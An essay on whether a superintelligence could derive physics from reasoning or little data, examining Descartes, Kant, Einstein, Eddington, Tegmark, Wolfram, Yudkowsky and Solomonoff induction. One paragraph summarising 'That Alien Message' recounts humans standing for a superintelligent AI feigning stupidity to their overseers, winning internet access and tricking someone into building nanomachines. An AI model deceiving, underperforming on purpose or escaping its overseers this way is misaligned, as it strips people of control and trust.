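# Could a Superintelligence Derive Fundamental Physics by Reasoning Alone, and What Would a Complete Theory Imply?

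## What it would mean to derive physics by reasoning

Fundamental physics is the search for the laws that govern all matter, forces and spacetime. Physicists found the current laws by combining mathematics with measurement, and philosophers have long disagreed about how much mathematics could establish without measurement. Artificial intelligence has made the disagreement practical. A superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every kind of thinking, might need fewer experiments than people have, and some writers suspect it would need almost none. Much of the dispute arises because the two sides are arguing about different claims. Gravity helps distinguish these claims because physicists have formulated a law for it twice (Newton in 1687, Einstein in 1915) and still have no established version that fits with quantum mechanics.

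### What physics has now

Two theories cover almost everything that experiments have tested. General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory, describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. The Standard Model, which took shape in the 1970s, is the quantum theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity: electromagnetism, the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together, and the weak force behind some kinds of radioactivity. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (Turyshev, 2025) treats these two theories, together with the standard model of cosmology, as the baseline that any new theory has to reproduce. The experimental tests are strict; the MICROSCOPE satellite experiment, for example, compared how titanium and platinum fall and found no difference at the level of about one part in $10^{15}$. Laboratory experiments have checked Newton's law of gravity down to distances of about 50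 micrometres.

The Standard Model also contains free parameters, numbers that the theory does not predict and that physicists have to measure. The usual count is 19. *Constraining particle physics models with gravitational waves from the early universe* (2025) lists them:

- the strengths of the three forces
- two numbers for the Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass
- the masses of the six quarks
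- the masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives
- three angles and a phase that govern how quarks turn into one another
- a number, so far indistinguishable from zero, for how differently the strong force treats matter and antimatter

Some physicists leave out the last one and get 18, as in *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026). The original theory gave neutrinos no mass, but experiments have since shown that they have some. Accounting for neutrino mass adds seven numbers, or nine if neutrinos are their own antiparticles. *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters* (Tegmark, Aguirre and colleagues, 2005) adds seven to the original 19 to reach 26, then five more from cosmology to reach 31.

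The values follow no obvious pattern. The number that sets the top quark's mass is close to 1, the electron's is about 0.000003, and the density of dark energy, in natural units, is about $10^{-123}$. According to *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders*, no framework yet accounts for all 18 of the Standard Model's parameters from first principles.

Current theories also leave gaps. Ordinary matter makes up only about 5% of the energy in the universe, by the figures in *Cosmology with an emergent Standard Model* (2025). Another 27% is dark matter, which astronomers know only through its gravity and which no Standard Model particle can explain. The remaining 68% is dark energy, the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. General relativity can describe that acceleration with a single constant, but nobody knows where the constant comes from. The universe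 also contains far more matter than antimatter. The Standard Model treats the two slightly differently, but *Multi-Hadron Scattering from Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics* (2026) describes the difference as far too small to explain the excess.

The lack of a theory of quantum gravity, which would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics, is a different kind of gap, because in this case no measurement contradicts current theory. General relativity works well as an effective theory, meaning that it is accurate below some energy regardless of what happens above it. Physicists expect it to fail near the Planck scale, about $10^{19}$ GeV, where quantum effects of gravity should become strong. Colliders reach roughly $10^{4}$ GeV, and Turyshev notes that nobody has directly observed gravity's quantum regime.

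### Laws, constants and initial conditions

Newton's law of gravity fits on one line:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The *form* of Newton's law of gravity is that two masses attract with a force proportional to their product and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The *constant* $G$ sets how strong gravity is, and Newton's theory does not predict its value. To predict where the planets will be, an astronomer also needs *initial conditions*, the position and velocity of each body at some moment. The physicist Hartle makes the same point with a tennis ball in *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe*. To predict the ball's path, one needs to know Newton's laws and also where the throw started, in what direction and how fast.

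Each of these can change while the others stay the same. With an inverse-cube law instead of an inverse-square one, planets would have no stable orbits. A larger $G$ would allow the same orbits, but the planets would move around them faster. Different starting positions would give a different solar system under the same law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* describes how philosophers and physicists use the same division when they ask whether the universe is finely tuned for life.

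Reasoning about nature could not produce the value of $G$ in standard units, about $6.67 \times 10^{-11}$, because that figure depends on how long people decided to make the metre. A theory could hope to predict only pure numbers, which have no units, and this is why Tegmark and colleagues state all 31 of their parameters as pure numbers. For gravity, one such number is $Gm_p^2/\hbar c$, where $m_p$ is the proton's mass, $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$ and $c$ is the speed of light. It measures how strongly two protons attract each other, and its value is about $5.9 \times 10^{-39}$.

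A theory of everything usually means one consistent theory of all fundamental particles, forces and spacetime, from which the known theories follow as approximations. Such a theory might settle the form of the laws without determining everything else about the universe. String theory, for instance, appears to allow a very large set of low-energy worlds with different constants, called the string landscape. Page (2006), in *Boundary Conditions and Predictions of Quantum Cosmology*, observes that people often use "theory of everything" for the dynamical laws alone, and that a full model of the universe also has to specify which solution of those laws is the actual one.

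The borders between the categories have moved before. Ptolemy and others thought fundamental law required orbits to be circular. Tegmark and colleagues point out that after Kepler and Newton, an orbit's shape became a matter of initial conditions. Initial conditions could also turn out to be tied to the laws. In *A Long View of Particle Physics*, Wilczek (2012) thinks it possible that the universe began in a very simple state, and that this state is not independent of the laws.

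### Reasoning, evidence and confirmation

Knowledge is *a priori* if one can have it by reasoning, without observing the world, like the knowledge that 17 is a prime number. *Empirical* knowledge depends on observation, like the knowledge that the Moon has craters. *Top-down* reasoning goes from general principles to particular laws and facts, and *bottom-up* reasoning goes from data to laws. Kepler worked largely bottom-up when he worked out the shapes of the planets' orbits from tables of observations. Einstein worked largely top-down, from principles about what any observer should be able to detect.

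Top-down reasoning is not the same as a priori reasoning, though people often treat it that way. One of Einstein's starting points was that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, which people discovered by dropping things. Similarly, physicists can now work out which chemical elements are possible without doing any chemistry. Wilczek calls such accounts a priori, but only "given the standard model", which itself came out of decades of experiments.

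Thinking of a hypothesis, having good reason to believe it and confirming it are also different achievements. The philosopher William Whewell separated similar steps in 1840. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he held that a discovery begins with a "happy thought", which the scientist develops into a conception that binds the known facts together and then tests. Einstein's hypothesis about gravity was that mass curves spacetime. He had good reason to believe it by late 1915, when his equations explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory had not. Public confirmation is usually dated to 1919, when Arthur Eddington's eclipse expeditions measured starlight bending near the Sun.

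People disagree about how far apart these steps are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) that the first two are nearly the same. If there are 100 million possible theories and each bit of evidence halves the number of candidates, picking out the right one takes about 27 bits. A test that lets through only one wrong theory in a million supplies about 20 bits and leaves around a hundred candidates. So Yudkowsky reasons that anyone who arrives at the right equations other than by luck must already have a great deal of evidence for them, and probably more than the minimum. The economist Robin Hanson replied under the essay that most theorists who feel sure of their theory are wrong, and that Einstein may have been one such confident theorist who happened to be right.

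### Four claims about what a superintelligence could do

With these distinctions in hand, the main positions are easier to separate.

| Claim | What the system may observe | What it means for gravity |
|---|---|---|
| No-data | Nothing at all | A mind without senses could work out that masses attract, and by what law |
| Little-data | A few ordinary observations, such as seconds of video | Some footage of a falling apple would be enough to find general relativity |
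| Existing-data | Every measurement people have already made | The present record would be enough to find the quantum theory of gravity |
| Candidate-only | The present record, then new experiments | An AI could write down the right quantum theory of gravity, but could not know it was right until new results came in |

The first three claims are nested. Anyone who accepts the no-data claim must also accept the little-data and existing-data claims, but the reverse isn't true, so refuting the falling-apple claim doesn't refute the existing-data claim. A person can also hold a claim about only one part of physics. The physicist Victor Stenger argued that the form of the laws follows from the weak requirement that they look the same from every point of view. The cosmologist Luke Barnes replied, in an exchange that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that both general relativity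 and the Standard Model have conceptually viable alternatives. Even if Stenger is right, his argument doesn't explain the masses of the quarks.

No existing language model can serve as a test of the claim that physics can be derived without data, because these models learn from text that people wrote after centuries of experiments. That text counts as data, just as a table of planetary positions does.

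The best-known statement of the little-data claim, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky 2008), is more careful than many retellings of it. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. Two frames show that the apple moves, and a third is needed to show that it accelerates. But general relativity would be only one hypothesis, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", with Newton's mechanics as its rival. Yudkowsky measures this against Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weights every computable hypothesis by the length of its shortest program. Others go further and hold that a few minutes of ordinary video would be enough to derive relativity, which would require having good reason to believe it.

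Einstein is the obvious precedent for the existing-data claim. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky describes general relativity as the product of data that physicists already had, which Einstein used more efficiently than anyone else. The open question is whether existing data is also enough to identify laws that nobody knows yet. The records of colliders, telescopes and gravitational-wave detectors may already single out one theory of quantum gravity that people have been too slow to see. Or several theories may fit everything on record, which philosophers call underdetermination.

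According to the candidate-only claim, an AI might produce the right theory but could not tell from the existing record that it was right. Two results from November 2026 illustrate the difference. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, within ten days, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. A computer can settle whether the proof is correct by checking every step. It can also check the mathematics of the gravity framework, but a consistent theory may still describe some other universe. The existing-data and candidate-only claims differ on whether anything short of a new measurement could rule that out.

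### Why forecasts of AI depend on the answer

AI has already made calculation in physics cheap. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a leading theorist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for an average of less than $3 per correct answer. Kagan-Kans adds that physics may not follow the same path as mathematics, because it depends on experiment.

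A little arithmetic shows how much that could matter. Let $f$ be the share of research time that goes into experiments, and suppose that AI makes all the rest $s$ times faster while experiments take as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

However large $s$ becomes, the speedup never exceeds $1/f$. If experiments take up half the total time, unlimited intelligence can at most double the pace; if they take up a tenth, it can increase the pace at most tenfold. The no-data claim implies that $f$ could fall to zero, which would remove the limit, while the candidate-only claim implies that $f$ stays above zero and may be large for some questions. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012. Turyshev's roadmap of experiments for fundamental physics runs past 2040.

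But $f$ need not stay fixed. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an undated answer on a question-and-answer site about AI, argues that theory can partly substitute for experiment, that people learn much less from each experiment than they could, and that a capable system could run many experiments in parallel. Thinking and measuring are also harder to separate than the formula implies. According to Turyshev, many frontier experiments are now limited mainly by imperfect calibration and uncertainty in the theory needed to interpret the results, rather than by too little data. Better reasoning could reduce some of these problems without a new machine.

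## The view that reason alone could reach the laws

Hardly any physicist has held without qualification that reason alone could reach the laws of physics, but a few very good ones have come close, as did some philosophers before them. We can check their derivations to see how much came from reasoning and how much from facts they already knew.

### Descartes and Kant

René Descartes tried to get the laws of motion from the nature of God. In his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he reasoned that God does not change, and so preserves the same total amount of motion that he gave the world at the creation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Physics* sets out the three laws that Descartes stated:

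- A body stays at rest or in motion unless something outside it intervenes.
- Left to itself, a body moves in a straight line.
- A body that hits a stronger one keeps all its motion, and a body that hits a weaker one loses as much as it passes on.

The laws about rest and straight lines were close to right, and Newton built both into his own first law. The collision law was wrong. Descartes measured motion as size times speed, ignoring direction, and concluded that a small body can never move a larger one that is at rest, however fast it arrives. Suppose a ball of size 2 hits a stationary ball of size 3 at speed 10. By Descartes's rule, the small ball bounces straight back at speed 10, and the total is 20 before and after. If the balls are perfectly elastic and size stands for mass, the small ball actually comes back at speed 2 and the large one moves off at speed 8, which raises Descartes's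 total from 20 to 28. The conserved quantity is mass times velocity, which counts backward motion as negative: $-4 + 24 = 20$. Even if one grants that God conserves some quantity, that premise does not determine which one.

Immanuel Kant held that a study of nature counts as proper science only if people can know its underlying laws a priori. But in *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), he did take one concept from experience. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) identifies it as the concept of matter as whatever can move in space. From this concept he derived three laws of mechanics: the total quantity of matter never changes, every change in matter has an external cause, and action always equals reaction.

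Kant argues that matter is conserved because the quantity of matter in a body is the number of its movable parts, and each part is a substance. He takes from general metaphysics that substances never begin or cease to exist, so the total cannot change. But the law is false. The Sun loses about four million tonnes of mass every second by shining, and an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate each other, leaving only light. Kant's other two laws, inertia and the equality of action and reaction, have lasted better, since both hold in Newtonian mechanics. But his premise that every change in matter needs an external cause fits badly with radioactivity, because nuclei decay, as far as anyone can tell, without anything disturbing them.

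### Einstein's Oxford lecture

People on both sides of this dispute quote Einstein, often from the same lecture, which he gave at Oxford on 10 June 1933 and published as *On the Method of Theoretical Physics* (Einstein, 1934). In it he held that "pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed", but a few minutes earlier he had said that propositions reached by logic alone are "completely empty as regards reality".

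The two remarks are compatible. Einstein thought that no one can deduce the basic concepts of a theory from experience, because Newton's mechanics and general relativity start from quite different concepts and both fit experience to a large extent. Theorists therefore have to invent the concepts, and their best guide is mathematical simplicity. His main example was gravity. Suppose that spacetime is a four-dimensional continuum with a metric, a rule for measuring distances within it. Then ask what are the simplest laws such a metric could obey. The answer is general relativity's equations for empty space. If one adds a suitable field and asks again, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism come out. (Einstein himself had reached general relativity by a less tidy route, with physical evidence along the way.)

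In Einstein's account, experience may suggest the concepts, and it remains "the sole criterion" of whether a piece of mathematics is useful in physics. He justified even his faith in simplicity by "our experience hitherto". By pure thought he meant a way of finding candidate laws, so his position in the lecture is far from the claim that reason could reach the laws without data.

In the lecture, Einstein also applied the method to a new problem, and the attempt failed. He and his colleague Walter Mayer had found mathematical objects that they called semivectors. The simplest equations for these seemed to explain why there are two sorts of elementary particle with different masses and opposite charges, by which he evidently meant the electron and the proton. Physicists later found that the proton consists of quarks and discovered many more particles, and the Standard Model does not use semivectors.

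### Eddington's numbers

Arthur Eddington, whose eclipse expeditions had helped to confirm general relativity, went much further than Einstein. From 1929 until his death in 1944, he worked on a theory meant to derive all the fundamental laws and constants from an analysis of how people observe and think. *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything* (Kragh, 2015) quotes his description of an intelligence that has never encountered our universe but knows the system of thought by which humans interpret their sensations. Eddington believed that such a mind could work out all the physics that people have learned by experiment. He thought it would infer the existence and properties of radium, but not the size of the Earth.

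Eddington's reason was that many apparent facts about nature are really facts about our methods. The philosopher C. D. Broad, in his 1940 review *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*, retells Eddington's analogy of a man who always fishes with the same net. The man notices that he never catches a fish below a certain size. He could announce this as a law about fish, or he could deduce it from the mesh of his net.

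Special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, was one of Eddington's better examples. No procedure can establish whether two distant events are simultaneous for everyone, or how fast a body moves through the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. So the laws must not depend on either, and Eddington held that this requirement leads to the theory's equations. The argument has some merit, but physicists learned from experiments that they could not detect motion through the ether.

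The centrepiece of the programme was the fine-structure constant $\alpha$, a pure number that measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Eddington worked with its inverse. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron involves an algebra with $4 \times 4 = 16$ independent elements, and in 1929 Eddington calculated

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = 16 + \frac{16 \times 15}{2} = 136$$

The number 136 is the count of independent entries in a symmetric table with 16 rows and 16 columns: 16 on the diagonal, and 120 more because each entry above the diagonal has a matching one below. The counting is correct, but almost nobody else could follow why the count should equal the strength of a force.

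Experiments kept giving a figure near 137 for the inverse of the fine-structure constant, while Eddington's theory gave 136. Eddington wrote at first that he could not persuade himself "that the fault lies with the theory". He later argued that any two elementary particles are indistinguishable and that this adds exactly one to the total. By 1932 he had settled on 137 and described it as the result of "pure deduction". *physical constants in python* (Cook, 2018) compares Eddington's figures with the measured value, which is about 137.036. The difference of 0.036 is more than a million times the uncertainty in modern measurements.

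Eddington also claimed to know exactly how many protons the universe contains. Weisstein, in *Eddington Number*, gives the figure as

$$136 \times 2^{256} \approx 1.575 \times 10^{79}$$

He added an equal number of electrons, counting a neutron as one proton plus one electron and a positron as minus one electron. He thought our senses and intellect determine how many particles matter appears to consist of, and that the total therefore could not have been different. The total assumes a closed, finite universe, and astronomers still do not know whether ours is finite.

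Some of Eddington's other results look impressive at first. Kragh reproduces a table comparing Eddington's values with the measurements of the 1940s. Three of Eddington's values appear here beside modern ones.

| Quantity | Eddington's value | Measured in the 1940s | Measured now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse fine-structure constant | 137 | 137.009 | 137.036 |
| Proton mass divided by electron mass | 1836.34 | 1836.27 | 1836.15 |
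| Hubble constant, the expansion rate of the universe (km/s per megaparsec) | 572.36 | 560 | about 70 |

The Hubble constant is the most damaging entry. Astronomers in Eddington's day had underestimated the distances to other galaxies, so their figure for the expansion rate was about eight times too high. Eddington's deduction agreed with that mistaken figure to within about 2%. There is no reason a derivation from pure thought would reproduce an observational error, so the measurements must have influenced the theory. Eddington could also choose which integers to combine and how, and with enough freedom of that kind a person can get close to almost any number. One version of the theory took the mass ratio from the two roots of a quadratic equation and got 1847.6, which is noticeably further from the measured value than the figure in the table.

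Physicists mostly rejected the theory for a different reason: its quantum mechanics was not the quantum mechanics they knew. In a polite criticism published in 1942, Dirac and two colleagues found that Eddington used concepts that had no place in quantum mechanics. Wolfgang Pauli had called the early work "romantic poetry, not physics". Erwin Schrödinger was enthusiastic for a while, then admitted that an important part of it was beyond him. Eddington's aim was more respectable. According to *Visions of Revolutions* (2011), Max Born dismissed Eddington's approach as "rubbish" in letters of 1944, but had written in 1935 that a perfect theory should derive $\alpha$ by mathematics without any experiment.

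Broad objected more generally that a valid argument from purely universal premises cannot end in a particular number, so one of Eddington's premises must already contain a number. As stated, this is too strict, since geometers can prove that there are exactly five regular solids without assuming the number five. But Broad was right to ask where the numbers came from. The best candidate he could think of was 4, for three dimensions of space and one of time, and Eddington did derive his 136 from a 4. People seem to have learned from experience that our world has four dimensions.

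### Tegmark: every consistent structure exists

Edward Milne, an Oxford astrophysicist of the same period, thought it sufficient that the theorems of his physics were free from contradictions. The trouble is that a great many incompatible theories meet that standard. The cosmologist Max Tegmark accepts this and concludes that all of them are true of some universe. The argument of Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, goes in steps:

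1. There is an external reality that is completely independent of humans.
2. A complete description of it must therefore make sense to any mind, including an alien or a future computer. It cannot rely on human concepts such as "particle" or "observer", which Tegmark calls baggage.
3. A description with no baggage can contain only abstract entities and the relations between them, and this is what he means by a mathematical structure.
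4. If two structures have exactly the same relations, they are the same structure. So external reality does not merely have a mathematical description. It is a mathematical structure.

Adding numbers and flipping a light switch can illustrate the last two steps. An even number plus an odd number is odd, and two odd numbers add up to an even one. Similarly, one flip of a switch changes the light, and two flips leave it as it was. Without the words "odd" and "flip", both cases reduce to the same table of relations between two elements, and nothing in the table shows whether it came from numbers or switches. Tegmark thinks the whole universe is like that table, but vastly larger.

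Tegmark had already gone further in the 1990s. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, he asked why a mathematical structure in which protons are 1836 times as heavy as electrons should be physically real when one with a ratio of 1996 is not. He answered that mathematical and physical existence are the same thing, so every consistent structure, including both of these, exists physically. On this view, the theory has no free parameters, and "an infinitely intelligent mathematician" could in principle derive everything about every universe, including what its inhabitants perceive.

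This is probably the strongest form of the no-data claim, but the mathematician would know all the universes and still not know which one is ours. Tegmark accepts this. The equations that physicists hope to find would specify only which universe we are in, like a "multiversal telephone number".

That number may be very long. A tiny program can print all the whole numbers, but a program that prints one particular hundred-digit number usually needs about 330 bits. Similarly, a description of all universes can be short even though a description of ours is long. Ten digits of the fine-structure constant take about 33 bits to specify, and if universes exist with every value, reasoning about the whole collection cannot determine the digits for ours.

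The argument's final step is also weak. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) accepts that there is an external reality and that it has a description free of anything subjective. It concludes only that the world *instantiates* a mathematical structure, much as three apples instantiate the number three without being the number three. Tegmark replies that any further property the world had outside the structure would have no observable effects. That may be a good reason not to care about the difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. The difference also matters for the no-data claim. If structures need something to instantiate them, then which structures are instantiated is a fact about the world that mathematics cannot settle.

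### Wolfram: every rule at once

Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the program Mathematica, reaches a similar position from computing. In his model, space is a network of abstract elements, and a simple rule repeatedly replaces small patterns in the network with other patterns. Matter and everything else in space are features of the network. This raises the question of why our universe follows its particular rule. Wolfram (2020), in *Computation All the Way Down*, answers that every possible rule applies at every step. The resulting object contains every conceivable universe. Because it includes every rule, there is only one such object and it could not have been different, so in his view the question of why we got this universe no longer arises.

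For Wolfram, our reference frame is what remains to be discovered, meaning our way of picking out one description from all those available. People see by light, which travels very fast compared with their thinking, so they find it natural to describe all of space at one moment and then at the next. A creature that relied on smell might not, because smells spread slowly. Wolfram expects any fundamental theory that people find to reflect them as much as it reflects the universe, which puts him closer to Eddington than to Tegmark on this point.

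In 2021, a year after launching the project, Wolfram made a bolder claim: general relativity and quantum mechanics emerge almost regardless of the underlying rule, for any observer with limited computing power. He compared this with the way gases obey the same large-scale laws whatever their molecules are like. If he is right, a mind could derive the form of both theories from little more than knowing that it is such an observer.

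However, the derivations need assumptions, including that space has a finite number of dimensions on large scales and that the universe is computational. Wolfram grants that the second "might not be true". In 2021 he said that direct experimental predictions were still to come. Without such predictions, the main evidence for the model is that it reproduces theories he already knew, and Eddington's table is a reason to be cautious about that kind of evidence.

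Wolfram also holds that all the rules are in some sense equivalent, because any universal computer can imitate any other. But knowing that a laptop can run both a chess program and a weather model does not help anyone find out the current weather. A mind that had deduced Wolfram's entire object would still need observations to find its own place in it.

### The argument from consistent alternatives

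Our laws of physics do not follow from logic alone. If they did, any universe with different laws would contain a contradiction. But a universe of point masses that obey only Newton's law of gravity seems consistent, and Tegmark lists one among his examples of mathematical structures. Mathematicians used the same kind of argument to show that Euclid's parallel postulate cannot be derived from his other axioms, by finding a consistent geometry in which the postulate fails.

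The argument requires only one consistent alternative to our laws, and the Newtonian universe may not be one. Zhihong Xia proved in 1992 that, among five suitably placed point masses, some can escape to infinity in a finite time, after which the equations give no answer. There are simpler alternatives, such as the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Each step completely determines the next, so no contradiction can arise, and a large enough grid can carry out any computation.

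A follower of Kant or Eddington could reply that the laws come from the conditions of human knowledge, so universes with other laws are possible but we could not know them. History counts against this. For two centuries physicists believed they lived in a Newtonian universe and had no difficulty thinking about it. Kant meant his own derivation to support Newton's mechanics, which turned out to be only approximately true.

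Another reply adds a single premise, that observers exist. This rules out some universes. Tegmark argues that stable atoms are impossible in a space with more than three dimensions, so it is unsurprising that we find only three. But the existence of observers is itself data, even if a mind could know it without observing the outside world. The premise also leaves a great deal open, since it is hard to see how life could depend on whether the inverse fine-structure constant is 137.036 or 137.037.

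Tegmark's main reply is to accept the argument completely. He holds that the Newtonian universe is consistent and therefore exists, but we happen not to live there. The physicist Don Page objected that contradictory structures cannot all describe reality, because one might contain spacetime and another might not. Tegmark answered that these are two different universes, and that structures assert nothing, so they cannot contradict each other.

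This answer avoids the contradiction but makes prediction much harder. If everything exists, one can predict an observation only by showing that most observers in our position would see it. Tegmark uses this reasoning to reject a universe of classical fields in which every possible starting state occurs. Nearly all those states are disordered, so nearly all observers there would be brains that had formed by chance and were about to fall apart. We are not such brains, so we do not live in that universe. A Newtonian universe with every possible starting state would presumably be ruled out for the same reason.

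But "most" has no definite meaning in an infinite collection until someone specifies how to count, which cosmologists call the measure problem. Half of the whole numbers seem to be even if one lists them as 1, 2, 3, 4, but only a third seem to be if one lists them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, with two odd numbers before each even one. Both lists eventually include every whole number. Tegmark correctly points out that the measure problem is also unsolved for less extravagant kinds of multiverse, but this does not help anyone derive the laws of physics.

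Tegmark has suggested a way to weight mathematical structures. If only computable structures exist, each has a finite description, and a description of $n$ bits can be given the weight $2^{-n}$. A structure that takes 100 bits to describe then counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 110. This resembles the weighting in Solomonoff induction, and it would help to explain why our laws are fairly simple. Tegmark acknowledges two difficulties. Virtually every successful theory in physics uses continuous quantities, which the restriction to computable structures forbids. The length of a description also depends on the code used to write it, and he knows of no obvious choice of code. Two mathematicians using different codes could therefore disagree about how likely they are to live under Newton's laws, and they would have to settle it by observation, for example of Mercury's orbit, because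 further reasoning within the theory would not.

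## The view that a few observations would be enough

Even if a mind needs observations to find our laws of physics, it might need very few. People usually cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* for this view. It is mostly a short story, but people tend to remember only its remark about a falling apple.

### An Earth full of Einsteins

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second. People treat the changes as binary digits and soon find that the pattern nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, or 512 groups of 32. They conclude that they are receiving a picture. It takes about seven weeks to arrive and contains 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte.

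After years of analysis, two main theories remain. The picture may show objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule, as in the Game of Life. Researchers show new students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Ten years later a second picture arrives. Its objects have moved slightly, in a way that fits the five-dimensional theory but none of the leading automata. The third picture shows how the motion is changing, and researchers have to make major revisions to their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

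The senders are rather dim beings who are apparently running this Earth as a simulation. The humans pretend to be stupid, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI and the senders for us.

In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, people learn less from the first three pictures than many readers remember. Their early equations are not enough to describe a whole universe, and after millennia of further pictures they still do not fully know the senders' physics. They later read some of the senders' physics papers and learn more from those experiments than the senders had. As a reader objected in the comments, they also start with mathematics and physics from their own world. Yudkowsky had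 already answered in the story that mathematicians would have invented projections and calculus even if they had never seen a solid object drawn on a flat surface or a ball speeding up. That is plausible, but they would also have invented much mathematics that does not describe the senders' world.

### How much evidence a theory needs

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his senses efficiently. From this he claims that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

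Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what can be learned from data. One more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he argues that these limits lie far above anything people achieve. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to them either.

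In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky applies the same accounting to Einstein, arguing that he needed most of his evidence just to single out the right equations. If that took 29.3 bits, it would be an odd coincidence if Einstein had collected 29.5, enough to think of the theory but barely enough to believe it. Yudkowsky says that hunches need evidence too, because a brain with 19 bits of evidence cannot pick out one target in a million, which takes 20.

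A theorist with too little evidence to identify the correct theory cannot find it reliably, but can guess it by luck. If a theory requires 27 bits of evidence and a theorist has 20, a guess at the other seven will be right one time in 128. If 128 theorists guess, on average one will be right, with no better grounds than the rest. This calculation illustrates Robin Hanson's objection. We cannot tell from Einstein's success alone whether he had enough evidence or made a lucky guess.

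If relativity takes hundreds of bits to specify, a mind watching through the webcam has to get those bits from the frames or from a prior preference for simple theories. Yudkowsky's ideal observer has such a preference built in.

### What Solomonoff induction guarantees

Ray Solomonoff proposed this ideal method of prediction in 1964. It treats everything observed as one long string of bits, and every hypothesis as a program that predicts the string. A hypothesis whose shortest program has $K$ bits starts with the weight

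$$2^{-K}$$

Each time a bit arrives, the method multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the bit, so any hypothesis that ruled the bit out drops to zero. The forecast for the next bit is the weighted average of the remaining hypotheses' forecasts.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the example of a string that starts with ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever is very short, while one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones also needs a counter. If the counter adds 20 bits, the first program has about a million times the weight of the second, so Solomonoff prediction assigns a high probability to another zero.

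The method's main attraction is that it makes few mistakes. Suppose a rule with a $K$-bit program generates the data, with no randomness. The true rule never loses weight, so the probability the mixture gives the whole observed string never falls below $2^{-K}$. But that probability falls by at least half whenever the mixture gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most $K$ times, however long the string is. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors on the order of $K$.

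For rules that involve chance, Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that bit number $t$ is a 1, and $M_t$ the probability that the method gives it. Then the total expected squared error, over an unlimited future, satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K \;\approx\; 0.35\,K$$

(*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound twice as large, because it also counts the error in the probability of a 0.) If the true rule takes 10,000 bits, the total is at most about 3,500. A forecast that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so one should expect at most about 14,000 forecasts that bad. A single uncompressed frame from a 1,280-by-720 webcam holds about 22 million bits.

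The theorem seems to strongly support the little-data claim, but it only bounds errors in prediction. $K$ has to cover everything that shapes the video, including the apple, the lighting and the camera, and these may take far more bits to describe than the laws of physics. The bound also limits the number of errors but not when they occur. A predictor could watch apples for a year almost without error, then make its remaining mistakes when someone first points the camera at Mercury. And if two hypotheses agree about all the data so far, the ratio of their weights doesn't change, so the method can predict very well without ever identifying the true law. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as the justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity, but three frames of video are a short sequence.

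### Why nobody can run it

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. It would have to run every possible program, and as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes, some programs never halt.

A better algorithm would not solve this, because every predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable patterns. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which is due to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any such predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor will never learn it. Even the ideal method has a guarantee only for data from computable sources, and Sterkenburg considers it hard to judge whether nature is one.

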